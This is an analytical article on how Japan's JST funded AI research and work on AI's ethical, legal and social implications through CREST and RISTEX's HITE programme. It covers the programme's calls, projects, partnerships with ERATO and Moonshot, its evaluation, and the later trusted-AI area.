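# AI research at the Japan Science and Technology Agency: CREST's technical programmes and RISTEX's HITE and RInCA programmes on ethics, law and society

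## How JST came to fund AI and its social effects separately, 2015 to 2019

The Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) is a public research funder under Japan's education and science ministry, MEXT. It funds much of its research on artificial intelligence through CREST, a programme for teams doing basic research. It has a separate institute, the Research Institute of Science and Technology for Society (RISTEX), for research on how technology affects people, law and institutions. In the spring and summer of 2016, CREST launched a research area on building AI and RISTEX launched one on living with it, called Human-Information Technology Ecosystem (HITE). HITE ran until March 2024.

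ELSI stands for the ethical, legal and social implications (or issues) of a technology. Under responsible research and innovation (RRI), researchers let social values shape their work from the start, whereas ELSI research may only study the effects. Tadashi Kobayashi, the head of RISTEX, argues in *科学技術・イノベーションと社会* (小林, 2024) that both are needed because what scientists can do is growing explosively, and somebody has to work out what they may do, what they must do and what they must not do, and who gets to decide.

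### How CREST and RISTEX choose and run projects

Each CREST research area serves a "strategic objective" set by the government ministry MEXT. JST opens the area, and a research supervisor picks the teams with the help of about ten advisers. According to JST's *Strategic Basic Research Programs* (2025), an area takes on 10 to 20 projects over several calls, and each team gets a total of 150 to 500 million yen for up to five and a half years. The supervisor can redirect a project, speed it up or stop it. PRESTO, the programme for individual researchers, works similarly, with 30 to 40 million yen per project. Under the current rules, a supervisor in either programme may also require applicants to bring in social scientists, so CREST's design does not exclude social research.

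RISTEX starts from a social problem. It has its origins in the 1999 World Conference on Science in Budapest, where participants added "science in society and science for society" to the older aim of producing knowledge. A Japanese study group followed this up in December 2000 and recommended research that would combine the natural sciences, humanities and social sciences to build new social systems. RISTEX's forerunner began work in 2001, took its present form in 2005 and moved fully to funding other people's research from 2006. RISTEX's *Co-Production and Co-Utilization of Knowledge with Society* (2023) describes its working cycle. Staff survey existing and expected problems and narrow them down with experts and the people affected. RISTEX then opens a "focus area" under a programme supervisor and funds projects that should end in a prototype solution, which it helps others to adopt. People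 with a stake in the problem take part throughout, including in the evaluation.

RISTEX and CREST are formally closely related. RISTEX runs its research within JST's Strategic Basic Research Programs, which also include CREST, and MEXT approved HITE's goals in April 2016 much as it sets objectives for CREST. JST separated the two more clearly in how it grouped its AI research.

### The AIP Network Laboratory

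In fiscal 2016 MEXT launched the AIP project (Advanced Integrated Intelligence Platform), which covers AI, big data, the internet of things and cybersecurity. JST and the research institute RIKEN carry it out. RIKEN set up a new centre, and JST created the AIP Network Laboratory, which links JST research areas that had previously run independently and has no building of its own. Its head, Setsuo Arikawa, described the lab to the science writer Yoshitaka Arafune in *AIPネットワークラボ 若手の躍動と連携で新しい発想を生む* (荒舩 2017). About 1,800 researchers had some part in it by then. The lab supported joint meetings between areas and gave young CREST researchers money for their own ideas.

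No RISTEX programme belonged to the AIP Network Lab. At a press conference in June 2016, JST (2016) showed a chart of the lab's member areas, all of them from CREST, PRESTO or ACT-I, a scheme for young researchers. HITE, then two months old, was not on the chart. One PRESTO area on it had "Innovative Social System Design" in its title, but its call was for information technology that would make such design possible. The lab's website, JST's *AIP Network Lab*, lists only CREST, PRESTO, ACT-I and the later ACT-X as its programmes. On HITE's site, RISTEX put the lab under "related links", separate from the organisations HITE belonged to. CREST areas have continued to join the AIP project, including one that JST opened in 2025.

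JST gives no reason for this in any of those places. The most likely reason is that the 2016 chart sorts its members by the MEXT objectives on information technology from fiscal 2013, 2014 and 2016, while HITE came out of RISTEX's own planning. As a result, the people JST paid to think about AI's effects were outside the network in which JST's AI researchers met each other.

HITE differed most sharply from the CREST area that opened that summer, "Development and Integration of Artificial Intelligence Technologies for Innovation Acceleration", under Minoru Etoh of the telephone company NTT Docomo. Because the field moved so fast, JST (2016) split the usual five and a half years in two and had teams start small, with a first phase of two and a half years. The teams were to combine AI techniques to help solve social problems and automate industry, whereas HITE dealt with the problems that AI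 itself might cause. Many of HITE's first applicants missed this difference.

### Planning HITE

RISTEX began planning in January 2015, during what Japanese researchers call the third AI boom, when deep learning had started to work. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford had estimated in 2013 that computers put 47% of US jobs at risk. The magazine of Japan's main computing society opened 2015 with a feature on whether the singularity, the point at which machines overtake human intelligence, was 30 years away. The fullest account of the planning is *「人と情報のエコシステム」研究開発領域 事後評価用資料* (國領, 2023). Jiro Kokuryo (國領), the Keio University professor who became HITE's supervisor, wrote it for HITE's final evaluation, so it is a self-assessment, though a fairly candid one.

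The preparation centred on interviews with 72 experts. Kokuryo (國領, 2020), in *人と情報技術の『なじんだ』社会の実現のための人文・社会科学*, counts 27 scholars from the humanities and social sciences, 19 information scientists and 22 people from companies and elsewhere, which adds up to only 68. The interviewers gave each person a chart with one axis running from big to small change and the other from optimism to pessimism, and asked them to draw freehand how they saw a society in which AI had spread. Kokuryo reproduces 33 of the answers, which range across the whole chart and include drawings by AI researchers, a philosopher, a macroeconomist and a professional board-game player.

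RISTEX concluded that people were talking about the technology in so many different images and metaphors that neither its benefits nor its risks were clear. It also concluded that, in Kokuryo's English version, "evaluation by experts only is insufficient". It held that developers should hear the subjective views of many kinds of people from the earliest stage of research, and that what counts as a problem should itself be open to discussion. The drawings support the conclusion about unclear benefits and risks better than the case for consulting more people, because they show only that well-informed people disagreed. RISTEX assumed that a wider group would judge better, as it already did in all its work.

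Other Japanese bodies were looking at AI and society, so RISTEX had to explain what remained to be done. 國領 reviews five of them. Three were government panels, one at the communications ministry and two at the Cabinet Office. They produced principles and lists of issues, but someone still had to do the continuing research behind these. The economy ministry's research institute did research, but only on economic effects and without open competition for funding. The fifth, RIKEN's AIP centre, had put a permanent group on AI in society inside a technical institute.

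RIKEN put the two kinds of research in one organisation. Its group still exists, and *社会における人工知能研究グループ研究成果* (橋田, 2026) covers work ranging from defences against attacks on AI models to the legal personhood of AI. The group's director, Koiti Hasida (橋田), also led a HITE project from 2018. Kokuryo saw the group more as a source of people than as a rival, and RISTEX funded several of its researchers.

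In his view, Japan lacked a place where ethical, legal and social research would run continuously alongside technical development and feed its results back to developers and the public. Few people worked on such questions, and without steady funding it was hard to train more. Some of this comparison must be hindsight, because RIKEN's centre was itself only getting started when HITE opened. However, there is some later evidence for the gap. In autumn 2023 HITE's managers surveyed their 24 projects, and 11 of the 16 that replied said the research would not have happened at all without HITE. Grant holders have good reason to please their funder, but these respondents chose a strong answer when milder ones were available.

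### Solving a problem and "socialising" a technology

RISTEX sorts its focus areas into two types. The problem-solving type deals with existing problems, such as protecting children from crime or helping a town adapt to an ageing population. The people affected already know who they are, so researchers can work with them. The other type is about "socialising" a technology, which here means finding out what difficulties will arise as it enters society and preparing responses. Because most of these difficulties lie in the future, the people they will affect may not know they have a stake, so a project has to identify them before it can consult them.

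HITE was of this second type, at a time when problem-solving was the norm at RISTEX. Kokuryo calls the choice somewhat daring, and thinks it went through smoothly because the whole government was starting AI initiatives at the time. HITE formally began on 28 April 2016. Its stated aim was a society in which people and information technology are in *najimi*, a Japanese word for things that have grown used to each other and fit. RISTEX deliberately left the word undefined, asked every applicant to propose a meaning, and settled on its own definition only as HITE was ending. HITE was to pursue this aim through a "coevolution platform", a loosely defined standing arrangement that would let technology and society adjust to each other.

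The plan was weak because it depended on developers listening to feedback, and most of the developers JST funded were in the AIP areas. RISTEX anticipated this problem. One theme in its first call, which RISTEX's *About HITE R&D Focus Area* still lists, was human-centred technology development in collaboration with other research funds. HITE later formed partnerships with technical projects to meet the same need.

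### The calls of 2016 to 2018

According to 國領, RISTEX made four calls for HITE, and the first two also offered "planning studies", grants of up to 3.3 million yen for about half a year, for teams with promising but unfinished ideas.

| Fiscal year | Project applications | Projects funded | Planning-study applications | Planning studies funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 54 | 5 | 13 | 6 |
| 2017 | 55 | 6 | 11 | 4 |
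| 2018 | 50 | 7 | – | – |
| 2019 (with the UK) | 31 | 6 | – | – |
| Total | 190 | 24 | 24 | 10 |

About one project application in eight succeeded. Most funded projects ran for about three and a half years, with direct costs of 16 to 67 million yen each.

At briefings in Tokyo and Kyoto for the first call, RISTEX told applicants that it would give priority to proposals that helped build the platform. Many instead proposed using information technology to solve a social problem, when HITE wanted people to identify the problems that information technology brings. The mistake was understandable, because RISTEX mostly funded problem-solving and CREST was inviting proposals on AI for social problems that same summer. The platform theme still drew the most proposals, while very few dealt with law or education.

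So RISTEX rewrote the call for 2017. The new text named the subject much more narrowly, as machines (software included) that learn, judge or even reproduce themselves without their makers' direct involvement, and the rethinking of the human role that this demands. Applicants could also treat the prior question of whether a machine can be autonomous at all. They now had to choose one of five categories:

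- methods for feeding social demands back into IT development
- methods for improving people's understanding of the technology
- ways of designing institutions that keep up with it
- communities for dialogue
- concepts on which a dialogue could rest

Proposals then covered the categories fairly evenly, with slightly fewer on dialogue communities. Kokuryo gives no count of off-target proposals for either year, so the spread of topics is the only sign of how well the rewrite worked. The planning studies proved useful, as three of the six projects funded in 2017 and two of the seven funded in 2018 had started as planning studies.

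In the 2018 call, which was meant to be the last, RISTEX asked for dialogue projects and received some. It chose one whose team included Arina Tsukada, the editor who had been producing HITE's booklets and had come up with the programme's Japanese name. Two other projects dealt with the control of personal data after the EU's data protection regulation came into force, and another examined whether an AI can have virtues.

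### Three projects from the first calls

Arisa Ema of the University of Tokyo, who studies the relations between science, technology and society, won one of the first five awards. In an interview for JST's *Human-Information Technology Ecosystem Vol.01*, she traces her interest to a public row in 2014 over a cover design of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence. The row made her notice that people who build information technology and people who study its social effects had nowhere to meet, and she and her colleagues started a group to bring them together. Its members visited a robot hotel and farms that had adopted new technology.

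Ema's HITE project looked for ways researchers could discover that other people hold different values before their technology is released and disputes begin. The team planned a prototype system to give researchers feedback as they worked, and a study of who would run and maintain it. Ema said she was looking more for good questions that everyone could tackle than for solutions. It is hard to tell how far the software got. Kokuryo admits that HITE gave up on putting several of its projects' software tools into use, but does not name them. Ema went on to help shape policy and has been a member of the government's AI Strategy Council since May 2023, though she was already on a communications ministry panel when her project began.

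Minoru Asada, a roboticist at Osaka University, took up legal personhood for AI in 2017. He reasoned that an autonomous system may act in ways its designer could not predict, and that existing law could then place too much liability on the designer or the user and discourage people from developing the technology. His team distinguished three levels of autonomy, according to whether a system has a purpose and whether it can rewrite that purpose. They set out to find a suitable legal treatment for each level, using older theories of how a company becomes a legal person, and planned to test the results in a mock trial with an android.

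Two other 2017 projects studied the same question in different ways, and HITE's managers brought the three teams together straight after the award. Kazuya Matsuura, a philosopher, compared ideas of responsibility in different cultures. Takako Yoshida, at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, used a virtual-reality hang-glider to study when a machine comes to feel like part of one's own body. A user who feels this way may believe they caused an accident that was the machine's doing, and take the blame for it.

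國領 summarises the three teams' progress to January 2020. Modern criminal law is based on the idea of a person with free will who controls an object. The teams argued that neuroscience has cast doubt on free will, and that a system that keeps learning after it leaves its developer cannot be fully controlled. They therefore looked to legal orders that did not assume the offender could have acted otherwise, including those of ancient India and Edo-period Japan. The argument about control is the stronger one, because doubts about free will would also count against punishing an ordinary burglar and so give no special reason to change the law for AI. The work reached government through Tatsuhiko Inatani, a Kyoto University law scholar on Asada's team, who sat on the economy ministry panel that published a draft report on new models of governance in December 2019. The panel's approach later became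 known as "agile governance".

The largest HITE grant, 67 million yen, went to the Keio economist Isamu Yamamoto for research on work. Under the grant, his colleague Daiji Kawaguchi of the University of Tokyo studied how industrial robots affected Japan's local labour markets. He looked for new jobs as well as lost ones, and asked where replacing workers made economic sense, whereas Frey and Osborne had asked which occupations a machine could technically replace. Robots increased the number of jobs, especially for blue-collar workers, but the population grew even faster, so the share of local people in work fell. Kawaguchi suggested that robots keep local industry going, so shops survive, the town can still pay for its schools and hospitals, and people without jobs stay too. This explanation was a hypothesis in 2020, and industrial robots may be a poor guide to what AI does to office work.

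### The joint call with the United Kingdom

In September 2018 RISTEX held a workshop with Britain's Economic and Social Research Council, at which seven researchers from the UK and ten from Japan looked for common questions. In May 2019 the two funders opened a joint call with the UK's Arts and Humanities Research Council, and RISTEX extended HITE from the normal six years to eight to accommodate it. Kokuryo believes this was RISTEX's first call with a foreign funder. A board with four assessors and a chair from each country made the final selection in London, choosing six of the 31 proposals.

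RISTEX (2019) told applicants that HITE's work so far had revealed differences between Western modernism and Japanese tradition in how people think about human autonomy and the relation between humans and machines. It wanted comparative research, and forms of governance that both sides could accept. Kokuryo's 2020 slides draw the contrast broadly, describing robots as tools or killers in the West and friends in Japan. This attributes a lot to national character, and a slide from another HITE project, on Japanese ideas of wellbeing, labels its East–West comparison a hypothesis. Research comparing two countries is at least a way to test the idea.

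Nobuko Nagase of Ochanomizu University and Ekaterina Hertog of Oxford asked what AI would do to unpaid work. Almost none of the many forecasts of the future of work covered cooking, cleaning or looking after children and old people. Those forecasts break a job into tasks and estimate how far a machine could do each one, and the project planned to apply the same method to the home with the help of time-use surveys. The team asked AI experts in Japan and the UK to estimate the potential for automating 17 kinds of housework and care. According to RISTEX's *Research Institute of Science and Technology for Society*, the results drew attention to gender inequality in Japanese households, and the BBC cited the survey. 國領 also credits the project with comparing what shapes the division of housework between men and women in the two countries. One of HITE's best-known results therefore rests on experts'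 guesses about the future, which is a little odd given the conclusion RISTEX had drawn from its own 72 interviews.

PATH-AI paired Hiroshi Nakagawa of RIKEN's AIP centre with David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. They wanted to know how privacy, agency and trust differ between the two cultures, and what those differences would mean for a "personal AI agent", a program that manages the terms on which its owner's data are shared. The hard cases were owners who cannot manage for themselves, such as small children, the very old, and the dead, who leave large amounts of data behind. The team planned to study the technology and law such agents would need and then make recommendations. The visible results are mostly in policy. Nakagawa advised Japan's competition authority on digital markets, and he and Ema wrote a proposal on how Japan should respond to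 the Council of Europe's AI treaty.

All six UK–Japan projects started in January 2020, just before the pandemic, and most needed about a year more than planned. RISTEX made no further calls for HITE, so it had chosen every HITE project almost three years before ChatGPT came out, and none was directly about generative AI.

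## HITE's joint work with technical projects, 2017 to 2024

To reach the people who develop technology, HITE's managers worked hard to arrange partnerships, first between HITE's own projects and later with large technical projects elsewhere in JST.

### Engineers in search of ethicists

In 2016 Akihiko Konagaya of the Tokyo Institute of Technology applied to HITE with a team of engineers developing molecular robots, tiny machines assembled from biological molecules such as DNA. The engineers saw that someone might one day turn such machines into weapons, and that a robot inside a patient's body would have to be safe. According to Kokuryo, Konagaya had attended a conference in the United States a few years earlier and seen ELSI research done alongside the engineering. He then looked for people in Japan who could do the same for his field, but found nobody.

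Ryuma Shineha, then at Seijo University, had the opposite problem, because his team studied the relations between science and society but knew few people in information technology. Its members had worked on genetically modified crops and nanotechnology, and they planned a "real-time technology assessment", which means examining a technology's likely social effects while researchers are still developing it. HITE gave each team a small planning grant and introduced them to each other. Shineha's team chose molecular robots as a technology to assess, and both teams won full projects in 2017.

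Together they produced guidelines for developing molecular robots. The guidelines rely on researchers governing themselves, so they offer weak protection against weapons, since anyone who wanted to build one could ignore them. But this is the clearest case in HITE of ELSI work reaching the people who make the technology, and it probably helped that the engineers had sought it. RISTEX funded a further project on self-governance in molecular robotics from 2021 to 2025, under HITE's successor RInCA.

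### Self-driving cars and criminal law

After a three-way conversation for one of HITE's booklets, the three 2017 projects on responsibility for AI accidents made a new concept of responsibility their shared topic. HITE's managers thought this could lead to policy proposals and arranged a separate study meeting on self-driving cars and criminal liability.

HITE held the meeting on 19 November 2018 jointly with a Nagoya University team from OPERA, a JST programme for research collaborations between universities and companies. About 80 people came, including lawyers, government officials and the president of JST. The head of an institute for automated-driving standards described the state of "level 2" and "level 3" cars and the safety standards based on it. A level 2 car needs a driver who watches the road the whole time, while a level 3 car drives itself in some conditions and hands control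 to the driver when it cannot. HITE's side made long-term proposals that allowed for a transition period.

Kokuryo says HITE learned from the meeting where government policy stood and got a sense of whether its own proposals were reasonable. He mentions no effect on the Nagoya team's work. The responsibility projects seem to have influenced lawyers and officials more than engineers, which fits their subject.

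### The Brain-AI Hybrid project asks for help

ERATO is a JST programme for large projects, each built around one lead researcher. In fiscal 2018 it started the Brain-AI Hybrid project of the neuroscientist Yuji Ikegaya, which had four lines of work:

- implanting sensor chips in rats' brains, so that the animals receive information they cannot normally sense, and studying how their abilities and behaviour change
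- using AI to decode information latent in the brain and feed it back, to show that this can teach new abilities
- connecting brains to the internet, for example to search the web or control household appliances
- linking several brains through AI so that individuals can share information

RISTEX's *ELSI initiative in BRAIN-AI Hybrid Technology* lists some of the difficulties. Information in a person's brain is about as private as information can be. Technology that enhances people's abilities could widen the gaps between them. And if someone makes a decision through a computer connected to their brain, it may be unclear who is responsible for it.

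The experts who selected the project for ERATO thought that it needed thorough ELSI work and that JST should help. The JST department in charge added an ELSI member to the project's review panel. After visiting the project, panel members said that it should take great care in presenting and explaining its results. In July 2019 the department asked RISTEX how to proceed. HITE was then the only RISTEX area dealing with ELSI.

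HITE's advisers worried that people might think the project's ethics were HITE's job if responsibilities were unclear. They also worried that the public might see the partnership as a way of shielding the scientists from criticism. HITE therefore wrote guidelines, which both sides accepted before they started. These said that the two sides would stay independent and split the costs, and that the ERATO researchers would learn to think about the ethics and social value of their own work. The two sides would first get to know each other, and would begin a full ELSI study only if that went well. The results later went on the ERATO project's website and not on HITE's, because HITE regarded the whole activity as the project's own ELSI work.

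These rules addressed the worry about responsibility well but did less about the worry over shielding, because one stated purpose of the partnership was to raise social acceptance of the technology. A group with that purpose may find it hard to conclude that the public is right to reject something.

### What the two sides did

The pandemic delayed the start until December 2020. The first phase had four meetings, in which the ERATO team presented its research, HITE's members explained the history and problems of ELSI, and Shineha led a discussion of the unease between researchers and society. At the fourth meeting, in April 2021, the participants proposed moving on to the second phase.

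The collaboration ran from July 2021 to March 2023 and included nine regular meetings and seven study sessions on the research. HITE supplied an ELSI team, a philosophy team and a media team. The partners also held two online workshops with members of the public and made a video and a booklet, JST's *BRAIN-AI × HITE*. They showed the scientists' doubts and dilemmas as well as their results, hoping that readers would respond with their own opinions. An artist drew the discussions for the same purpose.

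The largest piece of research was an opinion survey by Shineha, who had moved to Osaka University, and his colleague Shu Ishida. JST (2022) reports 2,000 responses from the public and 108 from neuroscientists. The public knew little about neuroscience but had hopes for it and was interested in many aspects of it, from possible uses to the protection of personal data. The neuroscientists seemed more likely than the public to see a need for ELSI and RRI work. JST is right to present this last finding only as a possibility, because neuroscientists who already cared about ethics may have been more willing to answer.

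This goes against the usual picture, in which scientists press ahead and a worried public holds them back. People who know little about a technology are unlikely to raise its ethical problems themselves. RISTEX planned follow-up workshops in which members of the public would help identify the issues.

Japan's debate on the ethics of neuroscience was also weak at the time. According to JST's full survey report, it had grown from the 2000s until about 2010 and then faded, while researchers abroad later proposed "neurorights", new legal rights concerning people's brains and brain data. Shineha and Ishida's centre at Osaka published five papers to help fill the gap, on subjects including neurorights, hidden bias and the ethics of manipulation.

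The partners also published a joint statement giving the project's view of the ethical problems. Its four parts cover the project's relation to ELSI, the problems the technology raises, the arguments against the technology, and how to think about the ELSI of science in general. The partners partly answered the worry about shielding by giving the objections their own section.

Afterwards the ERATO team told HITE that the ELSI activity had given it a new and broader view of its work and had earned it some public trust. The second benefit is uncomfortably close to what HITE's advisers had feared. Younger members of Ikegaya's laboratory attended the seminars, and Kokuryo thinks they learned the basics of ELSI there. He does not mention any experiment that the team changed or dropped as a result. The partnership probably affected how the scientists thought and talked about their research, but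 there is no sign that it affected their laboratory work.

### Avatars and a new measure of productivity

HITE's other large partner was Goal 1 of Moonshot, a Japanese government research programme with ten goals. JST manages Goal 1, which aims to free people from the limits of body, brain, space and time by 2050. Its researchers develop "cybernetic avatars", which are robots, virtual figures and related technologies that extend what a person can do, perceive or think. HITE worked with three Goal 1 projects and with Norihiro Hagita, the programme director.

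This partnership was harder to start because nobody had a definite question. HITE began with Japan's ageing population and shrinking workforce, two problems avatars are supposed to help with. It interviewed experts, mapped the problems and matching technologies, wrote scenarios for 2040, and then got stuck. Hagita said in one meeting that he wanted to use the partnership to think about what wealth is. That led HITE to look at productivity, which Moonshot had promised to raise.

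At an online seminar in August 2021, the two sides agreed that the usual measure, labour productivity, was flawed. It is output divided by labour input, so the easiest way to raise it is to employ only the most efficient people. Many of the avatar researchers wanted to help disabled and older people into work, and succeeding could lower the figure.

In November 2021 the partners tried to build wellbeing into the measure, but could not agree on how to quantify things like feeling secure or having contact with other people. HITE's team then went for months without a clear next step, and visited the three projects in late 2022 to understand them better. This stage took two years, though the partners had planned to finish it in about one.

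At a workshop in August 2023 HITE proposed a simpler idea, "inclusive productivity". It would leave values without a price to a separate assessment, and divide output by the total population instead of by labour input:

output per resident = output per worker × share of residents who work

Avatars could raise either factor, by helping workers produce more or helping more people work. Suppose a town has 100 residents, 50 of whom work and produce 10 units each. With the help of avatars, 10 more people start working and produce 6 units each.

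| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 100 | 100 |
| Workers | 50 | 60 |
| Total output | 500 | 560 |
| Output per worker | 10 | 9.3 |
| Output per resident | 5 | 5.6 |

Output per worker has fallen because the newcomers produce less than the old average, though nobody in the town has become less efficient. Output per resident has risen, and it would rise with any newcomer who produced anything.

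The new measure is very close to GDP per person and has the same gaps. It does not cover how people share the output, how long they work, whether they wanted the job, or any unpaid work. If the ten newcomers had been looking after elderly parents, the table would show the 60 units they gained for the town but not the care they stopped giving. The formula also leaves out wellbeing, which the partners had wanted to include, and the cost of the avatars. HITE drew up a diagram of how economic and other goals might fit together, but the diagram does not measure them.

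The August workshop produced some fierce arguments, and Kokuryo considers it a success that people from the three projects could argue about the same thing. He claims only a first step towards explaining Moonshot to the Cabinet Office and the public. He does not report that either Moonshot or the Cabinet Office adopted the measure.

### RISTEX's other partners in JST

RISTEX staff also studied ELSI with other JST departments outside HITE. RISTEX lists the brain-AI partnership as part of this work, along with studies of genome technologies, cultured meat and digital fabrication. It says that for cultured meat, the staff examined regulation, food safety, animal welfare and Japanese food culture, and held public discussions. For digital fabrication, they studied a narrow legal problem. Under Japanese law, someone who makes things at home with a 3D printer, for no profit, can be liable for defects,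 but insurers design most product-liability policies for manufacturers.

The genome study has lasted longest, and it works with a CREST area and a PRESTO area. In 2018 MEXT set a strategic objective on genome-scale DNA synthesis and stated in it that ELSI work was necessary. RISTEX set up a study group on genome ethics, and from fiscal 2021 it held joint workshops with the CREST and PRESTO researchers. It then mapped the ethical issues and how they relate to one another. Since fiscal 2023 it has been examining individual CREST projects in detail, four so far, and involving members of the public.

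RISTEX could therefore work closely with CREST, but HITE had no such arrangement with a CREST area on AI. Kokuryo's long, detailed account of HITE's outside partnerships includes no joint project or event with such an area, and neither does RISTEX's list. The nearest thing to a link was that a MEXT official responsible for information research attended HITE's first annual retreat.

The most likely explanation is that nobody from CREST asked HITE for help. ERATO and Moonshot both did, and in the genome case the ministry had called for ELSI work in advance. HITE depended on invitations and had no power to make a CREST supervisor cooperate, so its partnerships left out the JST researchers whose work was closest to its subject.

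### *Najimi*, the platform and the final evaluation

HITE used the word *najimi* for a good fit between people and technology. Under its final definition, technology and people's wellbeing should be able to advance together naturally. When a technology conflicts with the kind of society people want, they should be able to resolve the conflict, or at least have what they need to do so. About a third of the projects finished by then had described *najimi* as a balance that someone has to keep adjusting. One participant in HITE's closing discussions called it rather precarious.

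Another suggestion in those discussions was that *najimi* resembles AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems follow human intentions, preferences or ethical principles. Kokuryo regards alignment as a technical problem for developers, but one closely related to *najimi*. The main difference is that alignment researchers adjust the AI, whereas HITE also wanted to reconsider laws, institutions and people's own assumptions. *Najimi* is therefore broader, and it is much harder to tell whether anyone has achieved it.

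HITE's "coevolution platform" has the same difficulty. In 2019 RISTEX's evaluation committee, made up of outside experts, had found *najimi* abstract and the final form of the platform unclear. It wanted to know who would take part, at what stage of a technology's development, and who would use the platform after HITE closed. HITE's eventual answer was that HITE itself was the platform. Kokuryo lists six things such a platform must do:

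- anticipate issues
- create shared concepts
- provide places for debate
- communicate with the public
- look for practical answers with outside partners
- build a network of people

He judges that HITE largely met its goal by building a prototype and trying it out with ERATO and Moonshot.

In its final evaluation, the committee (2024) praised the two partnerships and thought other JST programmes should learn from them. It also valued the list of functions. But it found that the goal had never been specific enough to judge whether HITE had built the platform or, if not, why. It described the result as a proof of concept with no prospect yet of continuing, and could not tell from Kokuryo's report where he thought the projects as a whole had fallen short.

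The committee's judgement is more convincing than Kokuryo's. The goal was to create a lasting platform, but if HITE was that platform, it closed in March 2024. It also lacked the software tools that several projects had abandoned. HITE's more solid achievement was bringing people together. Of the 16 projects that answered its 2023 survey, 13 said the programme had widened their contacts with other researchers, and 11 said it had widened their contacts outside research.

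The committee would also have liked more work on generative AI, although HITE had chosen its last projects before the technology became widely used. It asked RISTEX to make future programmes flexible enough to reorganise or extend projects when a technology changes. Some HITE researchers responded to generative AI outside the programme. Hirotaka Osawa, who had led a HITE project on using science fiction to imagine future AI, became president of Japan's science fiction writers' club in 2022, and the club published recommendations on generative AI.

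The remaining problem was funding. ERATO, Moonshot and a private seminar partner had paid part of the costs of joint work, but not nearly enough to keep the platform going. Kokuryo considered turning it into an independent association, but thought this unrealistic without a strong sponsor. He was more hopeful about sharing HITE's contacts and methods with the ELSI centres that some universities were opening. HITE also planned its last retreat jointly with RInCA and the genome ethics group, to pass its network on to them. Kokuryo doubted that JST could run a permanent organisation for this work and asked it to keep funding similar programmes instead. The committee supported continued funding, but hoped that RISTEX would also act as a permanent base.

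Kokuryo notes that Moonshot and other large JST programmes had begun to set up their own ELSI teams. He wanted independent groups as well, because they can choose the people and methods that suit each partner. He was also thinking of international talks on AI, where Japan is represented by officials who change jobs often and so depend on researchers who stay with the subject. Most of those researchers were doing this work unpaid.

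## Social scientists inside CREST's trusted-AI area, from 2020

In 2020, while HITE was still running, CREST opened an AI area in which social research could be part of the technical projects themselves. MEXT had set a strategic objective, "Trusted AI", because AI was spreading through society and people were starting to doubt its safety and the data behind it. The objective had three goals:

- new AI techniques, for example ones that combine deep learning with logical reasoning
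- ways to make AI systems as reliable and safe as society expects
- ways to keep data trustworthy and to help people make decisions of their own

Akiko Aizawa (相澤), a computer scientist at the National Institute of Informatics, became the research supervisor. The fullest account of the area is her report for its mid-term evaluation, *「信頼される AI システムを支える基盤技術」研究領域中間評価用資料* (相澤 2025), which is a self-assessment, like Kokuryo's report on HITE. She wanted the teams to build their research around the person who trusts the AI. Some teams worked on the machine's performance anyway, and it took her several years to change that.

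### Choosing the teams

Applicants had to state what they meant by trustworthiness, how they would measure it and what effect their work would have on society or scholarship. Aizawa also asked them to consider members from outside computing and to explain why theirs was the best possible team. JST's 2022 call, *Core technologies for trusted quality AI systems*, recommends including people from ethics, law and philosophy, but only "if necessary".

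Over three calls, 128 teams applied and Aizawa chose 12, or 9%, which made the area somewhat harder to get into than HITE. Five teams started in 2020, four in 2021 and three in 2022. In the last two calls she also invited joint proposals with French researchers, but funded none of the eight she received.

Most of the social researchers were in the first five teams. Takayuki Ito's team included the social psychologist Susumu Ohnuma, and Kentaro Inui's included the philosopher Minao Kukita. Isao Echizen's team, which detects fake images, sound and text, included Kazutoshi Sasahara, who uses computational methods to study how fake news spreads. Masataka Goto's team on music recommendation had a social psychology group. Nearly all the main collaborators listed for the later teams in JST's *[Trusted quality AI systems] Year Started : 2021* and JST's *[Trusted quality AI systems] Year Started :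 2022* work in computing, engineering, statistics or medicine.

Two of the area's twelve advisers came from law and ethics: Masaki Fukuda, a specialist in communications law at Osaka University's centre for ELSI, and Yuko Murakami, a philosopher of information at Rikkyo University. Murakami had also advised HITE since 2016. The PRESTO area under the same objective had 15 advisers, and JST's *The Fundamental Technologies for Trustworthy AI* lists one of them in a faculty of humanities and social sciences.

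Each new team gave the others a seminar on the basics of its field. Ohnuma, Kukita and Sasahara gave the first three, in spring 2021. Ohnuma's was on citizen participation, and its title included the phrase "untrusted actors, trusted ways of deciding". This idea was useful for an area on trust because people may accept a decision from a body they distrust if they think it decided fairly. Thirty-seven people attended.

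### The money

The CREST teams had about ten times as much money per project as HITE's. The HITE figures below come from Kokuryo.

| | Trusted-AI area | HITE |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 12 | 24 |
| Total (million yen) | 3,729 | 787 |
| Average per project (million yen) | 311 | 32 |
| Largest project (million yen) | 387 | 67 |
| Usual length (years) | 5.5 | about 3.5 |

HITE's total includes 26 million yen for its ten planning studies, which the average leaves out. The total excludes universities' overheads. Aizawa does not say whether her figures include overheads, but they almost certainly do not, because she capped each team at 300 million yen before overheads and 11 of the 12 totals lie between 288 and 321 million.

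The gap is smaller per year, because CREST projects last longer, but it is still about sixfold. Some of it reflects the kind of work being funded. A philosopher mostly needs time and a few colleagues, while a CREST grant pays for several laboratories, and these teams were designing computer chips and surgical robots.

Social scientists may have been better funded inside CREST than at RISTEX. Ohnuma's group was one of four in Ito's team, which had the largest grant. An equal share would have been about 97 million yen, three times the average grant for a HITE project. Aizawa does not give the actual split, but even half of that share would have been more than most HITE projects received.

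### AI agents in group discussions

Ito, of Kyoto University, had already led a CREST project on online discussion from 2015 to 2021. Ito reports that his team ran more than 50 experiments, including one in which Nagoya collected residents' views for its city plan. Human moderators ran the early discussions, and the team used the records to work out how software could follow an argument.

In the new project the team put several AI agents into a social network alongside people. The agents speak on people's behalf, mediate between them and try to help the group agree. Ito calls this "hyperdemocracy".

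The team needed a way to measure the quality of a discussion to tell whether the agents helped. The social scientists produced a first version of a discussion quality index in fiscal 2021, according to Ito's report for that year. The next year, as Ito describes, the team tried it on a real public event where people had debated whether a local vote should decide on restarting a nuclear power plant. By fiscal 2024 a language model could do the scoring. This is probably the area's best example of social science and engineering complementing each other, because the engineers made it possible to apply the social scientists' measure to a large number of discussions.

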